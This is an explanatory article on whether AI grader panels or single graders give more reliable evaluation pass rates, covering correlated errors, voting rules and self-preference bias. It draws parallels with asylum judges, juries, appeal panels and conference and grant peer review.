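In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two responses to a risky prompt was safer. The 2,303 pairs of responses covered subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. Individual graders agreed with the human verdict on 62% to 71% of pairs, and each of three panels agreed with it on 70% or 71%.

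| Test | Measure | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues, mean of three question sets | Kappa | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Kohli, main data set | Accuracy | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Reese and colleagues | Kappa | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, five smaller models | Agreement | 66% | 69% | 70% |

In all four tests, the panel did better than its average member and about as well as its best. The differences between the panel and its best member are too small to be strong evidence, especially in the mental-health study, which had only 448 judgments.

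Agreement there depended more on the question than on whether Gemini or the panel did the grading. The panel's kappa was 0.97 for whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 for the vaguer question of whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion.

Not knowing which grader is best is a weaker reason to use a panel once an evaluator has a calibration set, because the reference judgments that test the panel can also identify its best member. But that member may not be the best on another task. In the Cohere experiment, Command R agreed with people most often on TriviaQA, while Claude 3 Haiku did so on the other two datasets. A panel offers some protection against choosing a bad grader, though it can sometimes outvote a good one.

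### What shared errors do to a pass rate

The voting-rule formulas assume that graders err independently. When graders share errors, every rule's result moves closer to a single grader's. Suppose again that half of the outputs are good, and each of three graders passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. In a simple model of shared errors, the three graders give one common verdict on 40% of outputs and judge the rest independently. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.4 among the good outputs and among the bad ones.

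| Voting rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38% | 47% | 60% |
| Majority | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Any single pass | 83% | 74% | 60% |

The majority's pass rate hardly changes, because it was already close to each grader's own 60%. Replacing one typical grader with a majority panel should therefore often give a similar pass rate. The pass rate can still change when panel members differ in strictness, as it did in Shu's study of programs.

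Requiring all three graders to approve an output is much less strict than it would be if their errors were independent. In the example, this rule passes 47% of outputs instead of 38%, and 14% of the bad ones instead of 3%.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) all accept the same false claim. The researchers took true claims and made 300 of them false by changing a number and another 300 by changing a name. The models then judged the claims without any reference material. All three accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number was wrong, and 18.1 times as often when a name was wrong.

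The second ratio is probably larger because the graders were better at spotting wrong names. Their errors were about equally correlated in both sets, at 0.40 and 0.37. If three graders err independently, all three will accept 6.4% of false claims when each accepts 40%, but only 0.3% when each accepts 15%. In the simple model above, correlations like those in the study would multiply the first figure by about 3 and the second by about 17.

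When the same graders received a trusted reference with each claim, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. Some of their shared errors may therefore have occurred because none of the models knew the relevant facts, in which case adding another similar model would have helped little. Zhou and Lin suggest first testing a panel on claims known to be false. If its members' errors are correlated and it unanimously accepts clearly more of these claims than it would if the errors were independent, the evaluator should check the claims it accepts against references.

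Larger panels can be unanimously wrong too. Kohli's nine graders all gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and that label was wrong for 9.1% of those 319. If the graders were independent and similarly accurate, about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would be wrong.

### Unanimous panels on database queries

When every grader on a panel must accept an output for it to pass, adding a grader can only lower the panel's acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs or leave them unchanged. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, February 2026) examined this trade-off for all 63 panels that six models can form. Fifteen open-weight models wrote database queries for 82 plain-language requests about an online store, and the six that wrote the best queries became the graders.

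Each grader judged the 492 queries these six models wrote. It saw the request, the query and the database's structure, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The reference judgment came from running each query on ten test databases and comparing the results with those of a human-written query.

Single graders differed widely. Some accepted nearly all of the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones, while others accepted far fewer of both. The best panels of two or three accepted just under 100% of the correct queries and somewhat less than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, at fairly uniform rates, but they also accepted fewer correct ones. The only panel of six continued this trend.

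If three graders each accepted 60% of the wrong queries and their errors were independent, they would unanimously accept only 22% of those queries. The best panels of three may have accepted considerably more, which would be another sign of shared errors, but the reported figures are too approximate to be sure.

The pass rates depend on how many of the 492 queries were correct. Five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, so 90% is a plausible guess for that share. The first row below resembles the best panels of two or three, and the other two rows show hypothetical stricter panels.

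| Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted | Pass rate if 90% are correct | Pass rate if 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 94% | 90% |
| 98% | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 20% | 74% | 68% |

When 90% of the queries are correct, rejecting many more of the wrong ones lowers the pass rate by only four points. An 18-point drop in the acceptance rate for correct queries lowers it by another 16. A large unanimous panel may suit a company that wants to keep wrong queries out of its software and can send the rejected ones to a person. But the panel's pass rate would probably greatly underestimate how often the model is right.

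Panels of the same size also gave different results depending on their members. Those that included OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were often among the best at separating correct queries from wrong ones, while those with Gemma 3 27B or Code Llama 34B were more often near the bottom. Ullah and Serwadda conclude that evaluators should choose graders from among the strongest query writers. In their own results, though, CodeGemma 7B wrote correct queries for almost all requests but was the worst single grader.

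The same panel could also be good at judging one model's queries and poor at judging another's. The larger gpt-oss model's acceptance rate was more than 80 points higher for Code Llama's correct queries than for its wrong ones, compared with a gap of just under 40 points over all 492 queries. Code Llama did not separate its own correct queries from its wrong ones at all. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because if 90% of the queries were correct, the six models produced only about 49 wrong ones in total.

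### Choosing the members

If strong models share many errors, the most accurate individual graders may not form the best panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and tried every way of replacing one or two of them. They did this on three sentence tasks and a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, some replacement made the panel both more accurate and more varied in its errors.

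Among the panels that were more accurate than the starting panel, those with the most varied errors beat it by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The study's measure of variety, a different kind of effective size from the one in the formula, rose by 25% to 56%. The models removed from the panel ranked 1st to 6th in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. The panel lost little from removing a strong model because the strong models were partly redundant.

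These accuracy gains may shrink on new data. Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 items to choose each panel from thousands of candidates and to measure its accuracy. A difference of 0.1 points is a single item. An evaluator could avoid this problem by choosing the panel on one set of outputs and testing it on another.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried to choose panel members whose biases would cancel out. They tested each grader by adding an irrelevant feature to a response, such as an apology at the start, and asking which version was safer. An apology doesn't make a harmful response safer, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. Command R usually chose the version without the apology.

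The researchers' most carefully chosen panel was Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, picked partly because the order of the two responses biased Sonnet and Llama in opposite directions. This panel was the least sensitive to irrelevant features overall, but apologies and order still affected it. This is partly because Sonnet and Llama both strongly favored apologies, and two members with the same bias can outvote the third. The researchers had used these tests to choose the members, so the panel might do worse on other data.

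A grader may also favor answers from models related to it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A grader from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts and saw each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No model graded its own answers.

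Awuni and colleagues tested whether graders favor their own model family by comparing how the same answers fared with different graders. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other three, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Checking only whether a grader prefers its own family's answers isn't enough, because those answers may be better. By that measure, the Qwen grader appeared to favor its own family by 16 points and the Yi grader not at all, which mostly reflected how good the two families' answers were.

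| Model family | Extra support from its own family's grader, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 7.6 |
| Yi | 7.6 |
| Llama | 3.4 |
| All four | 6.7 |

The graders still preferred answers from their own model family after the researchers controlled for people's judgments of which answer was better, using only comparisons where two annotators agreed. Familiarity may be part of the cause, because the graders found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This is a statistical association and doesn't establish the cause, since text that is easier to predict could also be better.

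A mixed panel reduces graders' preference for answers from their own model family but does not remove it. If one of four graders shares a family with an answer, the average extra support is a quarter of 6.7 points, or about 1.7. A shift that small can still decide a close comparison. When one grader on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel, which had one grader from each family. Leaving one family out of the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

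Each of these outcomes is the winner of a comparison between two answers, so the 18.5% does not measure a change in pass rate. A different winner does not show whether either answer would pass on its own, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the win totals. In 55.4% of cases, a grader also chose a different winner when the two answers swapped places, and the researchers counted those cases as ties.

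The Cohere experiment provides more direct evidence about pass rates, because its graders judged each response correct or incorrect. On one set of questions, each model that was both a grader and a test subject received its most generous accuracy score, relative to the human figure, from itself. Evaluators can avoid this error by excluding a system's model family from the panel that grades it. But if each system then has a different panel, differences in strictness between the panels can distort the comparison.

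## Single judges, panels and juries in courts

Courts also choose between a single judge and a panel or jury, and some have kept enough records to show what difference this makes. Researchers can count asylum grants or convictions the way they count passes in AI evaluations. But nobody knows for certain which applicants faced persecution or which defendants were guilty, so there is no reference judgment to determine which judge is right when one grants asylum more often than another.

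### Judges in the same asylum court

In US immigration courts, a single judge decides whether an asylum seeker has a well-founded fear of persecution. *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares these judges across more than 198,000 decisions from October 1994 to April 2007. The courts reportedly assigned cases largely at random, so judges in the same court should have received similar mixes of strong and weak claims.

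Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 2% to 93% for people who had first applied for asylum on their own initiative, and from 2% to 72% for those who applied only after the government had begun to deport them.

GAO compared judges by their odds of granting asylum, or grants per denial. A judge with a 93% grant rate makes about 13 grants per denial, and one with a 3% rate makes about 0.03, so the first judge's odds are about 430 times the second's. The table shows four courts' results for people who applied on their own initiative.

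| Court | Judges | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Odds ratio from these rates | Odds ratio after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arlington | 6 | 19% | 61% | 7 | 6 |
| Boston | 8 | 8% | 55% | 14 | 13 |
| Miami | 29 | 2% | 72% | 126 | 122 |
| New York | 38 | 3% | 93% | 430 | 420 |

The controls are the applicant's nationality, the period of the decision, and whether the applicant had a lawyer, claimed dependents or applied within a year of arrival. They barely changed the ratios, as one would expect if judges in the same court received similar cases. GAO had no data on the merits of the claims, so random assignment is the main reason to think the merits were also spread evenly across judges.

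GAO describes the New York difference as a likelihood 420 times greater, which is easy to misread as a ratio of grant rates. A grant rate of 93% is 31 times a rate of 3%.

Chance explains little of the spread. Even over 50 cases, the observed grant rate of a judge with a true rate of 40% would rarely differ from that by more than 14 points. Large courts have more extreme judges partly because they have more judges, but even the third most generous judge in New York had 35 times the odds of granting a case that the third least generous had. Odds differ by that much between grant rates of 86% and 15%, for example.

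Asylum grant rates also vary widely between judges when applicants share a nationality. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found in *Refugee Roulette* that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. In GAO's analysis of Chinese applicants in New York, 84% of the judges differed significantly from the court's average judge.

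A judge's background poorly predicts how often that judge grants asylum. After controls, male judges' odds of granting asylum were about 60% of female judges' odds, and judges with less than three and a half years of experience granted it somewhat less often than those with three and a half to ten years. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also linked grant rates to judges' earlier careers, but GAO found no significant effect of previous immigration work for the government or a nonprofit. GAO concluded that the characteristics it had data on could not explain the large differences between judges.

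Of the court evidence, this applies most directly to AI graders, because each judge decides alone and all of them apply the same law. An AI evaluation may be even more exposed to one grader's strictness, because most evaluations send every output to the same grader. A court divides its cases among many judges, so their differences partly average out in its overall grant rate. If New York had sent all of these applicants to one judge, the court's grant rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 93%.

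### From three members to one on appeal

Asylum seekers who lose before an immigration judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which usually decides from the written record. Until March 2002, panels of three Board members decided asylum appeals and explained their decisions in writing. After that, a single member could decide an appeal and could uphold the judge's ruling without giving reasons.

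The share of decisions that favored the applicant then fell from 21% to 10%. GAO counted a decision as favorable if the Board granted asylum, rejected a government appeal against a grant, or sent the case back to the immigration judge.

| Applicants | Favorable, October 1997 to March 2002 | Favorable, March 2002 to September 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied on their own initiative, with a lawyer | 23% | 13% |
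| Applied on their own initiative, without a lawyer | 10% | 7% |
| Applied after deportation proceedings began, with a lawyer | 26% | 9% |
| Applied after deportation proceedings began, without a lawyer | 19% | 5% |

A change in the mix of these four groups cannot explain the fall. More of the later applicants had lawyers, and applicants with lawyers had better results. If each group had kept its earlier favorable rate, the overall rate would have risen slightly, to about 22%.

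Other things changed along with the number of deciders. A rule issued in August 2002 made single-member decisions the default, set deadlines, and required the Board to accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong. Previously, the Board had considered the facts afresh. The rule also cut the Board from 23 authorized members to 11, and the members who left may have been more or less generous than those who stayed. Meanwhile, the Board was clearing a backlog, and its asylum decisions rose from about 12,000 in 2001 to more than 22,000 a year, so the appeals may have differed in ways the table does not capture.

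The 11-point fall is therefore the effect of the whole reform. Some of it may come from the shortcut for upholding a ruling, which members used in 44% of asylum cases. With the shortcut, a member under a deadline could reject an appeal with less work than it took to grant one. Similarly, an AI evaluator who replaced a panel with one grader and rewrote the grading prompt at the same time would have trouble telling how much each change affected the pass rate.

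After the reform, panels of three still decided a few appeals, and their results were very different from those of single members.

| Fiscal year | Share of appeals decided by panels | Favorable, panels | Favorable, single members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9% | 37% | 6% |
| 2005 | 7% | 54% | 7% |
| 2006 | 8% | 74% | 9% |
| All three years | 8% | 52% | 7% |

Single members were the default, so the 8% of appeals that reached a panel were probably unusual. The success rates of 7% before single members and 52% before panels therefore don't show that a panel hearing raised an applicant's chances by that much. Suppose that 106 of every 1,000 appeals deserve to succeed, and that panels and single members would all recognize exactly those. If 80 appeals go to panels, including 42 of the deserving ones, applicants will win 52% of panel cases and 7% of single-member cases. This matches the gap in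 the table, even though panels and single members would judge every case identically.

Two other comparisons also point to the choice of cases. Before the reform, when panels heard asylum appeals of every kind, they favored the applicant only 21% of the time. Voting alone also could not produce a rate of 52% on ordinary cases. If each of three members favors 7% of applicants, even a rule that required only one favorable vote would produce a rate of at most 21%. The panels' favorable rate doubled between 2004 and 2006, but this could also reflect a change in which appeals they received.

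AI evaluators can create the same problem by sending only doubtful outputs to a panel. They then can't compare the panel's pass rate on those outputs with a single grader's pass rate on the rest.

### Judges and juries at the same trials

Studies of trial judges and juries avoid this problem because both see the same case. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 US judges how they would have decided criminal cases that juries had tried in front of them. The judges answered for 3,576 trials from the 1950s. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They asked the judges to record their own verdict before they heard the jury's.

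Some trials ended with a hung jury, meaning the jurors could not agree on a verdict. The table includes half of these trials as convictions and half as acquittals, as Kalven and Zeisel did.

| | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury agreed | 78% | 75% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquitted | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicted | 3% | 6% |
| Judges' conviction rate | 83% | 81% |
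| Juries' conviction rate | 67% | 68% |

Judges and juries agreed at almost the same rate in the two studies, which were nearly fifty years apart. In both, judges would have convicted more often than juries, by 16 percentage points in the first study and 13 in the second. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) likewise describes juries as overwhelmingly the more lenient side when the two disagreed in this research.

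The judges' verdicts were hypothetical, however, and a judge might decide differently if a defendant's freedom depended on the verdict. The newer study lacked a usable verdict from the judge in 79 trials, and its organizers had looked for courts with enough hung juries to study.

In civil trials, Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed in 79% of personal injury cases, according to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*. When they disagreed, juries were no more inclined than judges to favor the person suing. Judges and juries therefore agreed about as often as in criminal trials, but there was little or no difference in their overall outcomes, while in criminal trials the difference was large.

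The contrast suggests that the gap in criminal trials depends on the legal standard. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Kalven and Zeisel thought that juries demanded stronger proof than judges did. Eisenberg and colleagues tested this by asking judges and jurors to rate the evidence against the defendant from 1 to 7. In cases that judges rated 4, the judges would have convicted 65% of defendants, while juries convicted about half. In cases that judges rated 5, the figures were over 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. Judges and juries seem to have responded to the evidence in similar ways but applied different thresholds, much as two AI graders might give similar scores but use different cut-offs. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements.

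In cases where the evidence was of medium strength, from 3 to 5, judges would have convicted about 78% of defendants and juries convicted 61%. These figures were nearly the same whether the ratings came from judges or jurors. In weak cases, the source of the ratings mattered a great deal:

| Who rated the evidence as weak | Trials | Judge would convict | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 26 | 7 | 12 |
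| The jury | 29 | 12 | 5 |

Judges and juries each look more lenient than the other in cases where they themselves rated the evidence as weak. This is probably because someone who thinks the evidence is weak is also less likely to convict. A comparison of AI graders could be skewed in the same way if evaluators used one grader's scores to choose borderline outputs, then compared that grader's pass rate on them with another's. Choosing the outputs with ratings from a separate source would avoid this.

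The difference between judges and juries also varied by place. These figures leave out hung juries.

| Location | Trials | Agreement | Judges would convict | Juries convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67 | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| Phoenix area | 79 | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| Bronx | 68 | 66% | 76% | 63% |
| Washington, DC | 76 | 64% | 88% | 58% |

The gap ranges from 30 points in Washington to a slight difference in the other direction around Phoenix, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the variation may come from case selection. If lawyers expect a city's juries to acquit, they may settle different cases with plea bargains, which changes the mix that goes to trial. A gap between two deciders on one set of cases may therefore not hold on another, and the same is true of two AI graders.

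None of this isolates the effect of using a group. A jury has more members than a single judge, but its members also lack legal training, discuss the case and need to agree. Kalven and Zeisel thought that jurors in close cases gave weight to values outside the law, so juries may partly be judging something different. PoliSciData's *Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?*, a blog analysis with preliminary results, reports that judges are harsher even than jurors who decide alone. If so, replacing the judge with one ordinary citizen would account for part of the gap.

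### Jury size and unanimity

Comparing large juries with small ones comes closer to isolating the effect of group size. Criminal juries traditionally have twelve members, but the US Supreme Court allowed smaller ones in 1970. The Court is now reconsidering that decision, as Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*. The current case involves a Florida chiropractor convicted by a six-person jury of practicing with a suspended license. In November 2026 the justices agreed to let the federal government join the oral argument, as Lowrey (2026) reports in *Justices Let DOJ Argue In Case Over Criminal Jury Size*.

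*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies of six- and twelve-member juries, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Nine studies examined real juries, and eight used mock juries, whose members watch or read about a trial and try to reach a verdict. Larger juries discussed the case for longer (by 44 minutes on average in real trials) and failed to agree on a verdict more often.

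It is fairly well established that larger juries hang more often. Smith and Saks (2008), in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*, report that they did so in 11 of the 15 studies that allowed the comparison, and that the combined result was statistically significant. The essay argues for juries of twelve, and Saks worked on the meta-analysis, but they also report results that do not help their case.

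Nobody knows the correct verdict in most trials, so researchers comparing juries of different sizes measured consistency. They showed the same mock trial to many juries and counted how often a jury's verdict matched the one most juries reached. Larger juries matched it slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. In civil cases, six-person juries have been less consistent than larger ones when setting an amount of money. Smith and Saks cite one later experiment in which smaller juries' punitive awards varied more, and another in which their awards were also larger on average.

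There is less evidence about whether jury size changes the conviction rate. Comparing real conviction rates before and after a change in jury size would not settle the question, because lawyers can respond by taking different cases to trial. Experiments avoid that problem but can miss an effect if the case is too one-sided. In one early experiment, eight six-person juries and eight twelve-person juries heard the same civil trial. More than three-quarters of the jurors favored the defendant from the start. Six of the smaller juries and seven of the larger ones found for the defendant, and the other three hung, so the experiment could not show whether size would matter in a closer case. An evaluator who compares AI panels only on obviously good or bad outputs will also find little difference between them.

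Larger juries probably hang more often because a dissenter is more likely to have an ally. Suppose 10% of the population would hold a minority view of a case. A random jury of twelve has a 72% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 47% for a jury of six. The chance of including at least two is 34% for twelve and 11% for six. Smith and Saks cite an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a united majority of three swayed people more than a majority of eight with one dissenter.

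Some of this reasoning applies to AI panels. A larger panel is more likely to include a grader with an unusual reading of the rules, like the Thai bar examiner who considered a missing legal provision fatal. In courts, a study of 133 California trials found that juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries of twelve to have at most one Black member, according to the National Center for State Courts. But the calculation assumes that members are drawn independently from a varied population, and AI graders share so many errors that nine were worth about two in Kohli's study. A larger jury can also miss a minority view if its members are too similar. The part about allies depends on discussion, so it doesn't apply to AI graders that vote separately.

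When an AI panel must be unanimous to pass an output, one objection fails it. But a criminal jury that must be unanimous has to agree to acquit as well as to convict, so a single holdout produces a hung jury instead of an acquittal. The closest equivalent in an AI evaluation is a panel that leaves an output unscored when its members disagree.

In Kalven and Zeisel's study, 5.5% of juries hung, and 8.8% did in the newer one. Hung juries would be much more common if jurors voted independently. If each of twelve jurors had a 95% chance of voting for the same verdict, all twelve would vote for it only 54% of the time, and nearly all the other trials would end without a verdict. Discussion and pressure from the majority probably explain much of the difference, although in some trials the evidence may be so clear that everyone agrees from the start.

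Those two figures also limit how much a majority rule could change the conviction rate if it only resolved hung juries. If every hung jury had convicted, the rate would have risen from about 64% in both studies to 70% in the first and 72% in the second. The rate would have stayed the same if they had all acquitted. Hung juries may have been more likely to convict than acquit, since judges would have convicted in roughly four-fifths of those trials.

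The real effect of a majority rule could be larger, because it may also change how jurors deliberate. Jurors who can outvote a dissenter have less reason to listen to one, and some unanimous verdicts might have been different if the majority could have ended the discussion earlier. Louisiana and Oregon used to allow non-unanimous criminal convictions, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that criminal juries must be unanimous.

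Changing from unanimity to majority voting is much simpler to study with AI graders that have already voted separately. The change doesn't affect their verdicts, so an evaluator can apply both rules to the same votes and compare the pass rates.

### Influence among appeal judges

Judges on an appeal panel also discuss cases, and their votes seem to depend on who sits with them. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues summarize a 1997 study in which the law professor Richard Revesz examined a federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to environmental rules. Judges appointed by Republican presidents voted more often to overturn a rule when an industry challenged its procedure, and judges appointed by Democrats did so more often when environmental groups challenged it.

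Revesz also looked at the composition of the three-judge panels. A judge was significantly more likely to vote against a rule if at least two panel members came from the party that could be expected to oppose it. When industry challenged a rule, for example, those members would be Republican appointees.

Suppose that judges of one party vote to overturn a rule 60% of the time and judges of the other party 30% of the time. If two judges from the first party and one from the second vote independently, a majority will overturn the rule about 50% of the time. If sitting together raises the first two judges' chance of voting to overturn to 70% and the third judge's to 45%, the panel will overturn the rule about 68% of the time. Someone who knew only how the judges voted on average would underestimate the panel's rate by about 18 points.

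The court's chief judge, Harry Edwards, strongly disputed Revesz's interpretation, arguing that law and collegiality determined the outcomes, rather than personal ideology. But collegiality also implies that judges take account of one another's views, so their votes would not be independent under his explanation either. Voting patterns cannot show whether a judge was persuaded by a colleague's argument or merely chose not to write a dissent.

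When AI graders judge separately, replacing one can change the panel's result but not the other graders' verdicts. An evaluator can therefore calculate the pass rate of any combination of graders from the verdicts they have already given. If the graders discuss each output first, a new member may change the others' verdicts too, so the evaluator has to run the new panel to find its pass rate.

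## Reviewers, examiners and auditors

In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees independently review about a tenth of the submitted papers, then compared their decisions.

### Two committees for the same papers

At NeurIPS, at least three reviewers usually score each paper, and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews, recommends whether to accept it. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the experiment they ran in 2014. They split the reviewers into two groups at random but divided the area chairs by hand, so that both groups had the needed expertise. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the larger 2021 experiment. Each paper had a new pair of committees, and neither was told that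 the paper had a second committee.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers the first committee accepted | 43 | 206 |
| Papers the second committee accepted | 44 | 195 |
| Papers both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Share on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row shows what would happen if both committees picked papers at random. If each accepts a share p, they disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the papers, which is 37.5% when p is 25%. The real committees disagreed about two-thirds as often as random ones would. In both years, the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted.

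The 2021 disagreement rate depends on how one counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count them as agreements, which is reasonable because both committees would probably have rejected most of them. Excluding them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, compared with the 38.7% expected by chance.

Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs had marked which decisions could easily go the other way, and counting those near misses as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. Some authors also put more effort into answering the more favorable set of reviews, and for 50 papers they answered only that set, which may have increased disagreement.

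The committees agreed least about the top papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Random choice would have produced an overlap of about one. Similarly, two AI evaluation panels with a very high cut-off could both report a 3% pass rate while passing almost entirely different outputs.

### Why the acceptance rates matched

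Although the committees often chose different papers, they accepted almost the same number. In 2021, the first committee alone accepted 107 papers and the second alone accepted 96, so their acceptance rates differed by only 1.2 percentage points despite 203 disagreements. A gap of 11 papers or more would have been quite likely if a coin flip had decided each of the 203 disagreements.

This doesn't show that the committees were equally strict by nature, because both in effect aimed at the conference's usual acceptance rate of a little under a quarter. The scoring scale refers to that rate. An 8 out of 10 means a paper belongs in the top half of accepted papers, and a 5 means it falls just below the acceptance threshold. In 2021, senior area chairs also adjusted decisions to make them consistent across area chairs. A committee of unusually harsh reviewers would still have been under pressure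 to accept enough papers to fill the program.

The random split would have hidden most differences in strictness anyway, because it spread harsh and generous reviewers across both committees. The experiments therefore show how much the choice of committee affects which papers pass, but they provide little evidence of how much a stricter committee would lower the pass rate. AI evaluations usually have no target pass rate, so a strict grader can fail most of the outputs.

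Cortes and Lawrence separated differences in reviewers' strictness from other sources of variation in about 6,000 scores from 2014. About 46% of the variation came from differences in quality that reviewers agreed on, and another 46% came from individual opinions about particular papers. The remaining 9% came from some reviewers scoring every paper higher or lower than others did, typically by about half a point on the ten-point scale. The organizers estimated these differences in strictness statistically and removed them from the scores before making decisions.

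The conference also needed a rule for papers on which the committees disagreed. It accepted a paper if either committee did, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. The two sets of verdicts show what different rules would have done:

| Rule | 2014 | 2021 | 2021, if the committees were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One committee decides | 26% | 23% | 23% |
| Both must accept | 13% | 11% | 5% |
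| Either may accept | 39% | 34% | 40% |

The choice between the last two rules changes the acceptance rate by a factor of three, although the two committees accepted papers at nearly identical rates. Good papers tended to do well with both committees, which narrowed the gap.

### Consistent decisions can still be wrong

If there is a right answer and two committees disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Committees that agree can still both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would make identical but poor choices because both accept papers according to how many references they list.

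Citation counts from seven years later give some idea of whether the 2014 reviewers chose well. Review scores had essentially no correlation with citations among the accepted papers (0.05), and a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers that could be traced. Reviewers seem to have been better at recognizing weak papers than at picking out the most influential ones. However, citations are only a rough measure of quality, and the accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

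Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if a committee makes mistakes, it is better for them to vary. A wrongly rejected paper then has a chance elsewhere, whereas consistent mistakes could shut out the same kind of paper every year. This is an argument against relying on the same grader for all AI evaluations. If one AI model graded every benchmark and scored a particular style of answer too low, systems with that style would lose points on all of them, and comparing the benchmarks would not reveal the problem.

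### Discussion in grant panels

Research funders often deal with disagreement among reviewers by holding a meeting. At the US National Institutes of Health, two or three reviewers read and score a proposal before the whole panel discusses it. Everyone on the panel then scores it, and the final score is usually the average of those scores.

Discussion makes the members of a panel agree more, but that doesn't mean a different panel would reach the same result. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, cites earlier work in which discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. Fogelholm and colleagues found the same for medical research proposals in 2012. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that the ratings in the 2012 study had a reliability of only about 0.23,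 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Both findings can be true. Suppose three reviewers on one panel give a proposal 4, 6 and 8, and three on another give it 6, 8 and 10. After discussion, everyone on the first panel settles on 6 and everyone on the second on 8. The reviewers within each panel now agree, but the panels are still two points apart. If the cut-off is 7, the proposal fails with the first panel and passes with the second, as it would have if each panel had averaged its original scores.

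Discussion also changes relatively few decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Even so, if a funder can afford 20 of 100 proposals and discussion changes the outcome for ten, five gain funding and five lose it, so a quarter of the winners are different. The funder's budget keeps the success rate the same, much as the usual acceptance rate does at NeurIPS.

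More reviewers should help if they judge separately. If r is the reliability of one reviewer's score, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent reviewers:

reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.2, a typical figure in several of the studies, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.43. Twelve reviewers raise it to 0.75, the conventional threshold for "good" reliability. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, which draws on 134,000 reviews from four funders, reports similar results. Average scores at those funders had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65, and reaching 0.75 would take 8 to 15 reviewers per application, more than most funders could afford. But some studies have found much higher agreement, including the one on the Marie Curie grants, where competition was strong and most proposals were good.

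Adding a second panel may be more useful than extending the discussion. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomized trial by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in which two independent panels scored applications for early-career fellowships. Using two panels improved agreement between reviewers and made the funding decisions more reliable.

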